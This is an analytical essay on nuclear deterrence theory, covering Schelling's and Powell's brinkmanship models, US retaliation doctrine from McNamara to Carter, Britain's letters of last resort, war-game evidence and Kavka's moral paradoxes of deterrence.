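A year later, Powell (1988) reported in *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* that greater resolve can lower a state's chance of prevailing, and even its expected payoff. This may be partly because a state that everyone expects to stand firm deters half-hearted challengers, so those that challenge it anyway are likely to be unusually determined. Powell also found that reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable. In the territorial example, a challenger that overestimates the defender's resolve doesn't act, and better information might persuade it to do so.

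Military strength hardly mattered in these early models. Schram and Kenkel (2024) group Powell's work with Barry Nalebuff's 1986 model as "contests of nerves", in which each side mainly chooses whether to stay in the crisis or leave it. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, conceded that he and others had left military power out largely by assumption. In some actual crises, using more force had strengthened a leader's position but raised the risk of escalation. When he added this trade-off, he found that a challenger uses less of its military power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side. A defender's resolve therefore has some value even in crises it does not prevent.

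### Punishing a little at a time

Brinkmanship relies on a risk that events will get out of control, and its steps differ in how likely they are to end in disaster. Powell contrasted it with limited retaliation, in which a state deliberately inflicts a small amount of damage while keeping the ability to inflict more, and the steps differ in how much they destroy. Journalists had occasionally suggested answering a Soviet invasion by destroying one Soviet city a day until the troops left, but Schelling complained in 1960 that hardly anyone had analysed the idea seriously.

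Suppose, in the territorial dispute, that the challenger loses 4 from each limited strike and the defender loses 4 from each reply. The defender can order the first strike deliberately, because it loses 4 to protect something worth 30. After seven exchanges, it would have lost nearly as much as the territory is worth to it, while the challenger would reach that point after two. This pressure doesn't depend on anything going wrong. In *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation*, Powell modelled this as bargaining under uncertainty and argued that a state inflicts limited damage to make its threat of future punishment more credible. His results suggest that states prefer relatively small and less destructive options.

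Limited nuclear reprisal and brinkmanship are hard to keep apart in practice. Schelling thought that a limited reprisal would do direct damage and also create a risk of all-out war, because nobody quite knew how the victim would react. A government that intended only to punish would therefore still be practising brinkmanship. But its reprisal would be certain to cause destruction, when an alert or a troop movement might have created the same pressure without killing anyone.

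### The leader who still has to launch

Pauly and McDermott's main objection to Schelling's analogy is that climbers can fall by accident, but a country cannot fight a nuclear war without someone giving the order to launch. An accident may sink a ship, bring down an aircraft or even set off a nuclear weapon, but there is no nuclear war unless the other side responds with nuclear weapons. They suggest imagining a cliff with ledges instead of a smooth slope. A climber who slips lands on the next ledge, perhaps injured, and can still decide whether to climb back up. If jumping was irrational at the top, it is irrational on every ledge, so two rational climbers should never reach the bottom.

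Pauly and McDermott quote a 1985 article in which Powell made a similar point about states whose forces can survive an attack. He wrote that if only an irrational act could turn a limited exchange into an unlimited one, and that act is implausible, then "there is nothing to be left to chance".

Both sides of this argument can cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's naval blockade pressured the Soviet Union by raising the possibility of shots at sea. During the crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and the fighters sent to meet it carried nuclear-armed missiles. Soviet forces shot down another U-2 over Cuba without Moscow's permission. American radars produced false warnings of a missile attack. Schelling's supporters can point to these incidents as proof that neither leader had full control. Yet after each of them, both leaders could still choose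 whether to escalate, and neither chose nuclear war. The economists Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, treat the crisis as a dynamic game of chicken in which both countries practised brinkmanship.

Pauly and McDermott think brinkmanship carries a real risk, which comes mostly from the people making the decisions. A leader who is humiliated or frightened may launch even though a calculation of costs and benefits says not to, and opponents know that people can react this way. An accident is dangerous because it provokes such a reaction. Leaders may also act on a false alarm, or a subordinate with authority to fire may do so without their order.

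This is closer to Schelling than it first appears. He listed panic and madness among the possible causes of war, and he ended his chapter by discussing why governments decide imperfectly. He wrote that a decision taken in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, which studies happen to be finished and how forceful particular advisers are. Pauly and McDermott explain more fully why a leader might make a disastrous choice, but the bargaining arithmetic stays the same. If a crisis has a 20 per cent chance of producing a serious incident, and a leader has a 10 per cent chance of responding to it by starting a nuclear war, the overall risk is 2 per cent, which is enough to make the challenger in the territorial dispute give way.

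Several scholars responded in a roundtable, *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023). Marika Landau-Wells argued that the threatener's real likelihood of launching matters less than what the target believes about it. She added that a mechanical failure that could happen at any time gives the target no reason to comply with a threat. Schelling had partly anticipated the second point, since he expected alerts and crises to make accidents more likely. But her first point does limit the theory, because even a real risk gives the threatener no leverage if the target cannot imagine how a crisis would lead to a launch.

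Joshua Rovner was more sceptical, arguing that leaders tend to overestimate how unified and disciplined their opponents are, so they may not believe that a competent adversary could lose control. A leader who appears mad may frighten people, but cannot easily convince them that complying will make them safe. Rovner suggested that brinkmanship threats may produce neither leverage nor escalation. Janice Gross Stein pointed to the war in Ukraine, where Washington neither matched Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats nor gave in to them. Instead, it warned that it would respond with severe conventional force if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon. Pauly and McDermott replied that the net effect of brinkmanship threats was still unclear, and allowed that luck might have played a larger part in Ukraine than anyone liked to admit.

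### Whether nuclear coercion works

The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017) that nuclear weapons help states defend themselves but are of little use for forcing others to change their behaviour. In an earlier article, they examined more than 200 compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001 and found that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. One would expect this if targets doubt that anyone would use nuclear weapons to win an ordinary dispute.

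Matthew Kroenig reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018). In earlier statistical work, he studied only crises between nuclear-armed states, divided into 52 pairings, and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. In his view, a superior arsenal lets a state destroy some of its enemy's weapons and so suffer less in a war, which makes it willing to run greater risks. In the territorial example, if superiority cut the defender's loss in a war from 1,050 to 500, the risk it would accept would rise from 2.9 to 6 per cent. Pauly and McDermott compare this to a climber who tries to cut the rope before pushing the other off. They note that the knife may be too blunt, or the other climber may see it and act first.

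These findings conflict less than the two books do, because the data measure different things. Many of the threats Sechser and Fuhrmann counted were aimed at states without nuclear weapons, which could not create the mutual risk of nuclear war that Schelling described. Kroenig's cases fit the theory better, but they are few, and each confrontation appears twice, once from each side. Governments also choose which crises to enter. A state with a weak arsenal may avoid a confrontation unless it cares a great deal about the outcome, and a state with a strong arsenal may pick fights it expects to win. Neither dataset can include the challenges that fear prevented, which would be deterrence's main successes.

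### After an all-out first strike

Schelling's threat works best when the stakes are limited and the opponent can still end the danger by giving way. An all-out first strike removes both conditions, since the attacker cannot bring back the cities by making a concession. Raising the risk of disaster makes no sense after the disaster has happened, and the theory of brinkmanship gives a surviving leader no better reason to retaliate.

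The theory can still matter before the attack, when the attacker is predicting what the survivors will do and may be deterred by even a small chance of retaliation. Schelling's reasons for doubting that governments fully control their decisions apply especially to a government that has just lost its capital. The attacker doesn't know who will survive, what they will have been told or whether they will obey orders. If five surviving commanders were each able to launch, and the attacker gave each an independent 1 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would fire would be about 5 per cent.

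Pauly and McDermott's objection is strongest for a second strike, since it would be very strange for one to happen without anyone ordering it. Their explanation also fits this case well, because an attacker has more reason to expect an enraged choice from people whose country it has just destroyed than from leaders arguing over a strip of territory. McDermott, who also co-wrote the essay on revenge discussed earlier, has since warned that new weapons, including artificial intelligence and hypersonic missiles, increase time pressure and the risk of misperception (McDermott 2026). The unpredictability that deters a deliberate attack can therefore also make a mistaken launch more likely.

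If the first strike is incomplete, both sides still have cities to lose and can bargain again. The defender could try to persuade the attacker to stop by destroying one target and holding back its remaining weapons, as in Powell's model of limited retaliation. That would give a second strike a purpose beyond revenge, but only if the surviving leaders could still communicate with their forces and the enemy, and had options other than launching everything or nothing.

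## How governments prepared for the decision to retaliate, 1962 onward

In 1961 an American president had few options between launching everything and launching nothing. The military's plan for nuclear war was the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP). According to the National Security Archive, a group that publishes declassified documents, the plan began as one massive strike on the Soviet Union and its allies, for use pre-emptively or in retaliation. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, wanted a plan that a president might have some reason to carry out.

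### From sparing cities to assured destruction

In a speech at Ann Arbor in June 1962, McNamara proposed that the United States answer a major attack by striking the enemy's military forces and sparing its population. The United States would hold back enough weapons to destroy Soviet cities, which would give the Soviet Union a strong incentive to spare American ones. This kind of second strike has a purpose because both sides still have cities to save.

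The idea needed Soviet cooperation, but Soviet commentators treated it as preparation for a first strike, since weapons that can destroy missiles in their silos are most useful before those missiles are launched. It also set no natural limit on the number of missiles, because the Air Force could cite each new Soviet missile as another target when asking for more of its own.

McNamara turned to assured destruction, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on the Soviet Union even after absorbing a first strike. By 1968 the Pentagon's standard was the ability to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, who had worked for McNamara, published the arithmetic behind such figures in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). By their estimate, 400 one-megaton warheads would kill 74 million people and destroy 76 per cent of Soviet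 industry. A second 400 would kill another 22 million but raise industrial damage by only one percentage point.

In a 1967 statement reproduced by the Boston broadcaster GBH, McNamara concluded that neither side could attack the other "without being destroyed in retaliation", and that this gave both the strongest motive to avoid nuclear war. Assured destruction determined how many weapons to buy but gave a president no reason to fire them after a first strike. McNamara's conclusion assumed that the attacked country would retaliate, which backward induction puts in doubt.

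In 1970, Richard Nixon asked whether a president under nuclear attack should be "left with the single option of ordering the mass destruction of enemy civilians", when the mass slaughter of Americans was certain to follow. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Schlesinger’s Limited Nuclear Options* quotes the passage.

By then the SIOP gave the President five options, and the targeting policy stressed large attacks on both Soviet nuclear forces and the industry that supported the war. But even the smallest option used 2,500 warheads, according to the US State Department's *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169*, a government review from 1973. Soviet leaders under attack by that many warheads could hardly have known that the President had chosen the mildest plan.

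### An attack that leaves the cities standing

Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the first agreements limiting strategic weapons, put Nixon's question most sharply. In two 1976 articles, *Assuring Strategic Stability in an Era of Détente* and *Deterring Our Deterrent*, he argued that the forces each side would have left after a Soviet attack mattered more than the forces it had before.

In the scenario that came out of this argument, the Soviet Union fires some of its large, accurate missiles at the roughly 1,000 American missile silos and at bomber bases and submarine ports, but spares American cities. The President still has submarines at sea, but their missiles are too inaccurate to destroy hardened silos and are useful mainly against cities. If he fires them at Soviet cities, the Soviet Union will destroy American cities with the missiles it has held in reserve. Otherwise he has to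 give way in the dispute that led to the attack.

In *The Effects of Nuclear War*, the congressional Office of Technology Assessment (1979) estimated that fallout from an attack on US missile silos could kill as many as 20 million Americans. But about 200 million would still be alive, and the President's decision on whether to retaliate would determine what happened to them.

The table shows illustrative payoffs for the President, in the units of the earlier games. The attack has lowered the President's payoff by 100, and giving way lowers it by another 50.

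| Response | What follows | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | The United States gives way in the dispute | −150 |
| Destroy Soviet cities | The Soviet Union destroys American cities | −1,000 |
| Limited reply | The Soviet Union stops | −110 |
| Limited reply | The Soviet Union destroys American cities | −1,000 |

If the only choice is between the first two rows, retaliation leaves the President 850 worse off. In the two-move game, where the first strike had already destroyed nearly everything, the difference was 50. A desire for revenge would have to be 17 times as strong to outweigh the loss, and it would have to last through more deliberation, since the government is intact and does not have to respond within the hour. This is the strongest case for the paradox because it is plausible that the leaders of a mostly undamaged country would weigh the consequences, even if the leaders of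 a ruined one would not.

### Limited options

James Schlesinger, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, had warned before Nitze's articles appeared that the growth of the Soviet missile force could give Moscow "a major one-sided counterforce capability", meaning that only the Soviet Union would be able to destroy the other side's land-based missiles. In January 1974 he announced a change in targeting policy, which became known as the Schlesinger doctrine. Planners would prepare a range of smaller strikes, so that the President could answer an attack in proportion and the Soviet Union would know that he could. He said the change implied no major new weapons.

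The last two rows of the table cover these options. Let q be the probability that the Soviet Union responds to a limited reply by destroying American cities. The President's expected payoff from the limited reply is −110 − 890q, which exceeds the −150 from holding back if q is below 40/890, or about 4.5 per cent. Limited retaliation is therefore rational only if the President is very confident that the war will stay limited.

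The size of the reply affects that confidence. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's Secretary of State, complained that many of the Pentagon's options were too timid. The Federation of American Scientists' *“Too Mild a Nuclear Option”?* describes a 1974 memo that records his worry that a very mild strike would persuade the enemy to persevere, reply in kind, or both. He wanted nuclear weapons to have a decisive military effect. But a decisive strike kills more people, and its victims are more likely to mistake it for the start of an all-out attack. Kissinger still argued to Nixon for flexibility, because he thought the idea of winning through virtually unlimited exchanges was becoming "increasingly irrational".

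Presidential Directive 59, which President Carter signed in July 1980, went further. It called for forces that could fight a prolonged nuclear war, with targets chosen during the war, and it gave more weight to targeting Soviet military forces, command posts and political leaders. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, called this the countervailing strategy. It was meant to convince Soviet leaders that no nuclear war could end in anything they would regard as victory.

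This aimed a second strike at targets that Soviet leaders were thought to value more than their citizens' lives. It also made a limited war harder to stop, because a strike that kills the other side's leaders, or cuts them off from their forces, removes the people who could order a ceasefire. This may push q in the table well above 4.5 per cent.

### Existential deterrence

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia, objected that both Nitze and the planners were treating nuclear war like an older kind of war, in which the side with more forces left could dictate terms. In *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984), he argued that having more missiles left would not let a side dictate terms when neither side could protect its cities. If the United States could still destroy Soviet society after losing its silos, a Soviet lead in remaining missiles would not make Soviet leaders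 any safer. The outcome would depend on which side was more willing to risk destruction, as in Schelling's account of brinkmanship.

McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, based his view of deterrence on what he had seen of leaders in office. In 1969 he wrote that real political leaders would regard a decision that brought even one hydrogen bomb down on one of their own cities as a catastrophic blunder. In a 1983 essay on the American Catholic bishops' letter about nuclear weapons, he called the effect of this fear "existential deterrence". He argued that large arsenals that can survive an attack deter simply by existing, because nobody can be sure what would happen once a nuclear war began, and that stated doctrine and detailed target lists make little difference.

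The attacker's side of Nitze's scenario supports him. If the Soviet Union values winning the dispute at 50 and counts the destruction of its cities as a loss of 1,000, the attack is worthwhile only if Soviet leaders put the chance of retaliation below 50/1,050, or about 4.8 per cent. Few leaders would risk their country on an estimate that low, because they would need to know that a president would calculate coolly after millions of citizens had died, and that an attack on 1,000 silos, which nobody could rehearse at full scale, would work the first time.

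Bundy's argument does not answer Nixon's question, because uncertainty that might deter an attacker does not help a president once an attack has happened. Existential deterrence also requires more preparation than the phrase suggests, since weapons will not deter an attacker who knows that nobody will be alive, informed and authorised to fire them. Even if Bundy was right about what deters, there may still be reason to want Schlesinger's smaller options in case deterrence fails.

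### Deciding before the warheads land

Governments also looked for ways to avoid making the decision after an attack. One was launch on warning, firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the incoming missiles land. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States, so after detection and checking, a president might have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch.

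Launch on warning undermines Nitze's scenario because the attacker can no longer count on finding missiles in the silos. It does less to make retaliation rational. If the incoming warheads are aimed only at silos, a president who fires at Soviet cities still turns a loss of 150 into a loss of 1,000. He may do so anyway because he cannot tell where all the warheads are heading, or because he would lose the missiles if he waited. The threat is more believable partly because he would have so little information when he carried it out.

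A government that launches on warning of an attack risks responding to a false alarm. In November 1979, a training exercise simulating a mass Soviet attack appeared on the live computers of North American air defence, and the following June a faulty chip generated reports of attacking missiles. Both times, duty officers checked the sensors directly and found nothing. Suppose that in a given year a real attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and always sets off the alarm, while a false alarm convincing enough to reach the President has a 1 in 100 chance. He would then receive ten false alarms for every real one, so a policy of always launching would, on average, start ten accidental wars for every real attack it answered.

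A leader can also delegate authority in advance, so that an attacker cannot prevent retaliation by killing the leader. This conflicted with President Truman's early insistence that his own office controlled the bomb. The Nuclear Secrecy Blog explains that he insisted on this because the bomb was a political weapon and only an elected civilian could decide to use it. Eisenhower later gave several senior commanders written authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or no means to reach the President.

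This arrangement weakens the President's control over nuclear weapons even before a war. Bundy warned Kennedy in January 1961 that, under the orders then in force, a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and couldn't reach the President could start a nuclear holocaust on his own initiative. The commander has no better reason to retaliate than the President had, but may be more likely to do so because officers are trained to fire. The Soviet Union also prepared for the possible loss of its leaders, in part by developing Perimeter, a partly automated command system.

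### The letters of last resort

Britain's prime minister decides on retaliation in advance and in writing. The country has four nuclear-armed submarines and has kept at least one at sea since 1969. Each carries an identical handwritten letter from the prime minister to its commander, locked in a safe inside another safe. The commander may open it only if an attack has killed both the prime minister and the person chosen to make nuclear decisions as a substitute.

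Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026), an Italian article published the day Andy Burnham became prime minister, describes how a new British prime minister writes the four letters on what to do in a nuclear attack. The Chief of the Defence Staff and other senior officers bring several drafts to the prime minister's office. The prime minister can use one or write something entirely different. The room has a shredder for the notes and unused drafts, and the navy destroys the previous prime minister's letters unopened.

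A British submarine commander first has to establish that Britain has been destroyed, without sending messages that could reveal the submarine's position. Under a 1983 procedure for the older Polaris submarines, the commander could begin opening the sealed instructions after four hours without any naval signals from Britain. According to an account quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2007), one of the last tests is whether *Today*, the BBC's morning radio news programme, has been off the air for several days. Retaliation after that long would not be hasty, but it would be too late to limit the damage from the original attack.

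The British government has never published the possible instructions. Farley (2008), in *Human Button*, a note on a BBC radio documentary of that name, lists four:

- retaliate
- do not retaliate
- use your own judgement
- place the submarine under American or Australian command

The list of options varies between accounts. Il Post names Canada as a possible ally. The version the Guardian published in 2016 includes "Go to Australia" but no explicit order not to retaliate. Pashby asked the Ministry of Defence for documents that would confirm the options (*Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held*, 2026). The ministry replied in July 2026 that it held none and that the Cabinet Office administers the letters.

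A letter of last resort moves the decision to a time before the attack, but it does not bind the prime minister as Schelling's commitments would, because the prime minister can replace it at any time. More importantly, like a secret doomsday machine, it cannot influence an attacker who never learns its contents. A prime minister who thinks retaliation would be pointless can therefore order restraint without weakening deterrence, provided the order stays secret. But an attacker can work this out too, and if the attacker is certain that prime ministers reason this way, the backward-induction argument also applies to the writing of the letter.

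An attacker has to guess what the letters say. *Какие письма пишут британские премьеры при вступлении в должность* (2026), an article in the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reported that experts think the letters may order nuclear use, forbid it or hand the submarine over to allies. Suppose that Russian planners see a 10 per cent chance that the letter orders retaliation and a 30 per cent chance that it leaves the choice to the commander, who would fire one time in five. The chance of retaliation is then 0.10 + 0.30 × 0.20, or 16 per cent. That is far above the 1 per cent needed in the two-move game, but it would not deter the attacker whose threshold was one third.

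James Callaghan and Denis Healey served in the same British governments but gave opposite answers about retaliation, which shows how hard it would have been to guess what Britain would do. Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, said in an interview used in the documentary that he would have retaliated even if Britain had already been destroyed. He added that if he had survived giving the order, he could never have forgiven himself. Healey had been Defence Secretary in the 1960s and was Callaghan's Chancellor. In an interview for GBH, he claimed some of the credit for flexible response, NATO's policy of using nuclear weapons in discrete steps. Yet he told the BBC that he would not have ordered retaliation even if a Soviet attack had destroyed Britain. Farley reports that Healey had to hide this during exercises to keep his job.

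Healey's statement is the more informative of the two. Anyone who supports the deterrent has a reason to say they would use it, whether or not they would, and Healey admitted the opposite decades after doing so could have harmed him. Statements by prime ministers in office call for the same caution. Theresa May answered "Yes" in Parliament in 2016 when an opponent asked whether she would authorise a strike that could kill 100,000 innocent people. Keir Starmer said before the 2024 election that having a deterrent meant being prepared to use it. Neither was talking specifically about retaliating after Britain had been destroyed.

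Tony Blair was less definite. In a 2017 interview, he suggested that a prime minister would find it hard to know the right thing to do in a nuclear war (Rampen, 2017, *Tony Blair talks about life as “a Trot”*). In 2025, David Cameron called writing the letters a chilling moment and said he had asked John Major, an earlier prime minister, how he had approached it. Burnham has said that he will keep the deterrent (Case, 2026, *Britain’s £50bn nuclear reckoning*). As an MP he consistently voted to renew it, but keeping the submarines does not commit him to any particular instruction in the letters.

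### What people do in war games

War games offer some evidence independent of what politicians say about themselves. In the early 1950s, two divisions of RAND created political-military simulations called the Cold War Games. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of these games, reports that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while the social scientists were restrained. An attacker trying to predict a second strike would therefore want to know who was making the decision as well as the payoffs.

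In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, Pauly (2018) used declassified records of war games that senior American officials took part in during the Cold War. He found that the players decided against nuclear attacks partly because they feared nuclear retaliation. They also worried about their reputations, or thought conventional weapons would work better.

The reasons for restraint that Pauly reports all assume a country that still has something to lose, which may not be true after an all-out first strike. They therefore don't show that real leaders would refuse to carry out a second strike. Pauly's findings apply much better to Nitze's scenario, in which the President holds back mainly for fear of further retaliation. To isolate pointless retaliation, researchers would have to design a game or survey that removed every remaining benefit and danger, then ask players whether they still wanted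 to fire.

In interviews published in 1995, General Andrian Danilevich, a senior officer on the Soviet General Staff, described a 1972 exercise involving Leonid Brezhnev. Staff officers told Brezhnev that an American first strike had killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed most of the country's industry. They then asked him to press a button that would launch three real missiles with dummy warheads. Brezhnev turned pale, trembled and repeatedly asked his defence minister to confirm that nothing would really happen. He pressed the button only after getting that assurance. The exercise showed how much he dreaded the decision, but not what he would have done if the missiles had been armed.

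## Kavka's three moral paradoxes, 1978

James Callaghan said that he would have retaliated if Britain had been destroyed, and that he could never have forgiven himself for it. A leader who holds both attitudes intends, if his country is attacked, to do something that his own conscience condemns. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) asked whether a good person can have such an intention, and whether forming it can be right. Schelling and other strategists had already shown that a threatener may gain by being irrational or by having fewer options. Kavka added three moral paradoxes, each of which contradicts a principle that most people take for granted.

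### Nation N

Kavka imagines a superpower, nation N. The threat of retaliation is N's only reliable protection against a nuclear attack by its rival, or against nuclear blackmail that could let the rival dominate the world. N is confident that the threat will work if it intends to carry it out, but fears that leaks or spies would expose a bluff. N also knows that if a surprise attack destroyed it, it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Retaliation would punish the guilty leaders and stop them ruling the postwar world, but it would kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery and perhaps release enough fallout to end the human race.

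Kavka called N's position a Special Deterrent Situation (SDS). A defender is in an SDS if it reasonably and correctly believes that four conditions hold:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, the defender probably has to form a conditional intention (an intention to do something if a stated condition comes about) to harm innocent people.
2. This intention would very likely deter the offence.
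3. The offence and the threatened retaliation would both do very great harm, in roughly similar amounts, or the retaliation would do less.
4. If the offence happened anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

The third condition fits the example badly, since a retaliation that might end the human race could do far more harm than the attack. In his 1987 book, Kavka replaced it with a requirement that having the intention be substantially better in utilitarian terms, considering both the probabilities and the amounts of harm.

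Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose an attack would kill 100 million people, and has a 60 per cent chance of happening if N does not intend to retaliate and a 2 per cent chance if it does. Without the intention, expected deaths are 60 million. If retaliation would kill another 100 million, the intention reduces expected deaths to 2 per cent of 200 million, or 4 million. Retaliation that killed a billion people would fail the 1978 condition but pass the 1987 one, because expected deaths would still be only 22 million. If retaliation killed 4 billion, nearly everyone alive in 1978, expected deaths would exceed 80 million and N would do better without the intention.

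The argument also needs a moral premise. Kavka assumed that when a very great deal is at stake, the right act is the most useful one, meaning the one with the highest expected utility, even if other moral considerations count against it. He then restricted this assumption in three ways:

- The stakes must be harms to avoid, not benefits to gain.
- People must be likely to suffer serious injustice if the agent does not do the most useful thing.
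- The act may carry at most a small risk that the agent will do something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent.

The third restriction is a concession to absolutists, who think that some acts are wrong whatever the consequences. They can accept the assumption as long as their prohibitions cover only the acts themselves. In the example, N has a 2 per cent risk of killing innocent people, which is the chance that deterrence fails.

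Nobody has reliable figures for the probability of nuclear war, so in 1987 Kavka widened the assumption to include cases in which nobody can calculate expected utilities but the possible outcomes differ enormously.

### Intending what it would be wrong to do

The first paradox is that it can be right to form an intention to do something that would be wrong to do. By the fourth condition, retaliation would be wrong. But forming the intention to retaliate is the most useful thing N can do, because it is likely to prevent a vast and unjust harm, with only a small risk that N will kill the innocent. Forming the intention is therefore right under the moral assumption.

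This contradicts the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows to be wrong. Kavka noted that philosophers seldom argued for this principle, though writers as different as Aquinas, Bentham and Kant seem to have accepted it. It works well in ordinary cases. A man who is about to commit murder when his victim dies of a heart attack seems as bad as a man who succeeds. The principle also seems to hold for conditional intentions. Someone who resolves to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again is not excused because the neighbour stays polite.

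N forms a deterrent intention to prevent the event that would call for retaliation. Kavka described such intentions as self-stultifying because, if they succeed, the occasion for acting on them never arises. N can want to have the intention without wanting to retaliate, though it has to accept some risk that it will retaliate.

Kavka traced the conflict to what he called autonomous effects, the effects an intention has whether or not the act follows. Most intentions matter only because they lead to acts, so it is usually reasonable to judge the intention by the act. But N's intention matters mainly because N's rival learns of it and does not attack. In the example, the intention reduces the expected deaths from an attack by 58 million, while the retaliation it might lead to adds an expected 2 million. Under the Wrongful Intentions Principle, the intention is wrong if the retaliation is wrong,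 so the reduction of 58 million does not count.

### Why a good person cannot form the intention

If forming the intention is right, N should presumably form it. The second paradox is that a rational and morally good agent cannot form the intention, because it knows that it would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. An agent that did not treat those reasons as conclusive would not be good, and one that did but was still disposed to retaliate would not be rational.

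The agent could simply vow to retaliate. Kavka allowed that a vow alone might give some exceptional people a disposition to act. He denied that this would be a rational intention, because a rational intention has to rest on the agent's reasons for doing the act, and here the agent has reasons only for having the intention. On his analysis, an intention is both the end of the act of forming it and the beginning of the intended act. The same reasons usually support both acts, but in a special deterrent situation they support forming the intention and oppose retaliating. Kavka later took up the question of whether reasons can divide in this way in his toxin puzzle and in a dispute with David Gauthier, in which David Lewis also took part.

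A vengeful agent has no such difficulty, because it wants to punish the attacker even if doing so harms other people. It can therefore do the right thing in an SDS when a good agent cannot. Kavka called the good agent "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". This inability contradicts the Right-Good Principle, which holds that an act is right if and only if a morally good person would do it in the same situation. Most people would allow exceptions for good people who are ignorant or imperfect, but N's difficulty comes from neither ignorance nor imperfection.

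### Corrupting oneself

The third paradox is that it can be right for a rational and good agent to try to corrupt itself. If the agent needs an intention that it cannot form while it remains good, it has a reason to become worse.

Strategists had already suggested handing the decision to retaliate to a vengeful person or a machine. Kavka called these retaliation-agents and added a third kind, the defender's own future self, altered to be willing to retaliate. A defender with no suitable colleague or machine might have to change themselves in this way.

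A leader cannot do this just by deciding to. He has to start a process, perhaps a programme of re-education, that he hopes will change his values. Kavka compared him to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a fine college hoping that his classmates' habits will rub off on him. The leader does not yet intend to kill anyone, but he knowingly risks becoming a person who would kill deliberately. He is more like a mild-mannered youth who joins a violent street gang than a driver who risks killing someone by accident while rushing a patient to hospital.

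The third paradox contradicts the Virtue Preservation Principle, which says that it is wrong to deliberately lose or reduce one's own virtue. Kavka thought that many people see this principle as fundamental to morality, and he illustrated their mixed feelings with three people in an SDS. The first refuses to corrupt himself and lets the disaster happen, so he seems too concerned with his own purity. The second succeeds in corrupting himself, so we suspect that he was never entirely good. The third sincerely tries to corrupt himself but fails because he is too virtuous. We are inclined to admire him most, although he is the only one who does not achieve his aim.

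Thomas Nagel had argued that the idea of a justified sacrifice of moral integrity is incoherent, because anyone justified in making the sacrifice would be preserving his integrity. Kavka replied that this would be true only if acting wrongly were the only way to lose one's virtue. People can also lose it by starting, for good reasons, a process that later makes them worse. The reply seems sound. In another of his examples, a social worker who joins a gang to reform it may be right to join and still pick up some of the gang's values.

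In a variant of the third paradox, the agent is already partly corrupt and willing to retaliate, and it would be wrong for him to reform. Kavka suggested that the nuclear powers might be in this position. If so, a leader who came to see how terrible retaliation would be, and let the change show, would do wrong by becoming a better person. This version is harder to dismiss than the original because leaders only have to stay as they are, rather than go through an unlikely programme of re-education.

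### Bluffing instead

One objection is that a good person who tried to corrupt himself would probably fail, so bluffing seems like a better plan. Kavka gave three replies. In some conceivable cases, self-corruption would be more likely to work than a bluff. An agent can also try both, and keep bluffing if he fails to corrupt himself. And a leader who is already willing to retaliate doesn't need to bluff; the question for him is whether to reform.

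The second reply depends on how much is at stake. Suppose a bluff leaves a 10 per cent chance of an attack that kills 100 million people, while a real intention leaves a 2 per cent chance. If an attempt at self-corruption succeeds only one time in ten, and failure does no harm, trying it lowers the overall chance of attack from 10 to 9.2 per cent. The attempt prevents an expected 800,000 deaths from attack and causes an expected 200,000 from retaliation. But failure might well do harm, because an enemy that learned of the attempt would also learn that the leader had been unwilling to retaliate.

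Kavka accepted that bluffing is usually promising, and that real SDSs would therefore be rare. A bluff is likely to fail when the defender is a poor liar or a group that has to decide collectively, or when the opponent is shrewd and knows the defender well. Much of this applies to a large democracy facing a rival with good spies. But Britain's secret letters of last resort make a bluff much easier to keep up, so Britain may not be in an SDS even if the United States is.

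Bluffing raises its own moral problem, because a leader who has secretly decided never to fire still needs officers who would obey an order to fire. Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* (1985) discusses an argument from Jeff McMahan's *Deterrence and Deontology* (1985). McMahan argued that anyone who thinks it wrong to intend retaliation must also think it wrong to implant that intention in others. They would then have to condemn bluffing as strongly as a real threat, which is absurd because a bluff carries no risk that the leader will order the weapons to be used.

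Dworkin replied that the officers intend only to obey orders. He added that two acts can both be wrong without being equally wrong. For example, someone forced to choose which of two pistols to fire at a baby should choose the one with five bullets in its chambers over the one with six, but neither act is permissible.

### The charge of murderous intent

Anthony Kenny had been using the Wrongful Intentions Principle against nuclear deterrence since the 1960s. In *The Logic of Deterrence*, Kenny (1985) argued that the British government faced a dilemma. It had said in a pamphlet that it would be madness for either side to attack the other, yet it threatened a nuclear attack as a deterrent. An enemy would have to think the government was either mad, if they believed the threat, or lying, if they didn't. Kenny conceded that the government might have meant only that striking first was madness,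 but he thought a second strike was hardly better morally and would not serve a devastated country's interests either.

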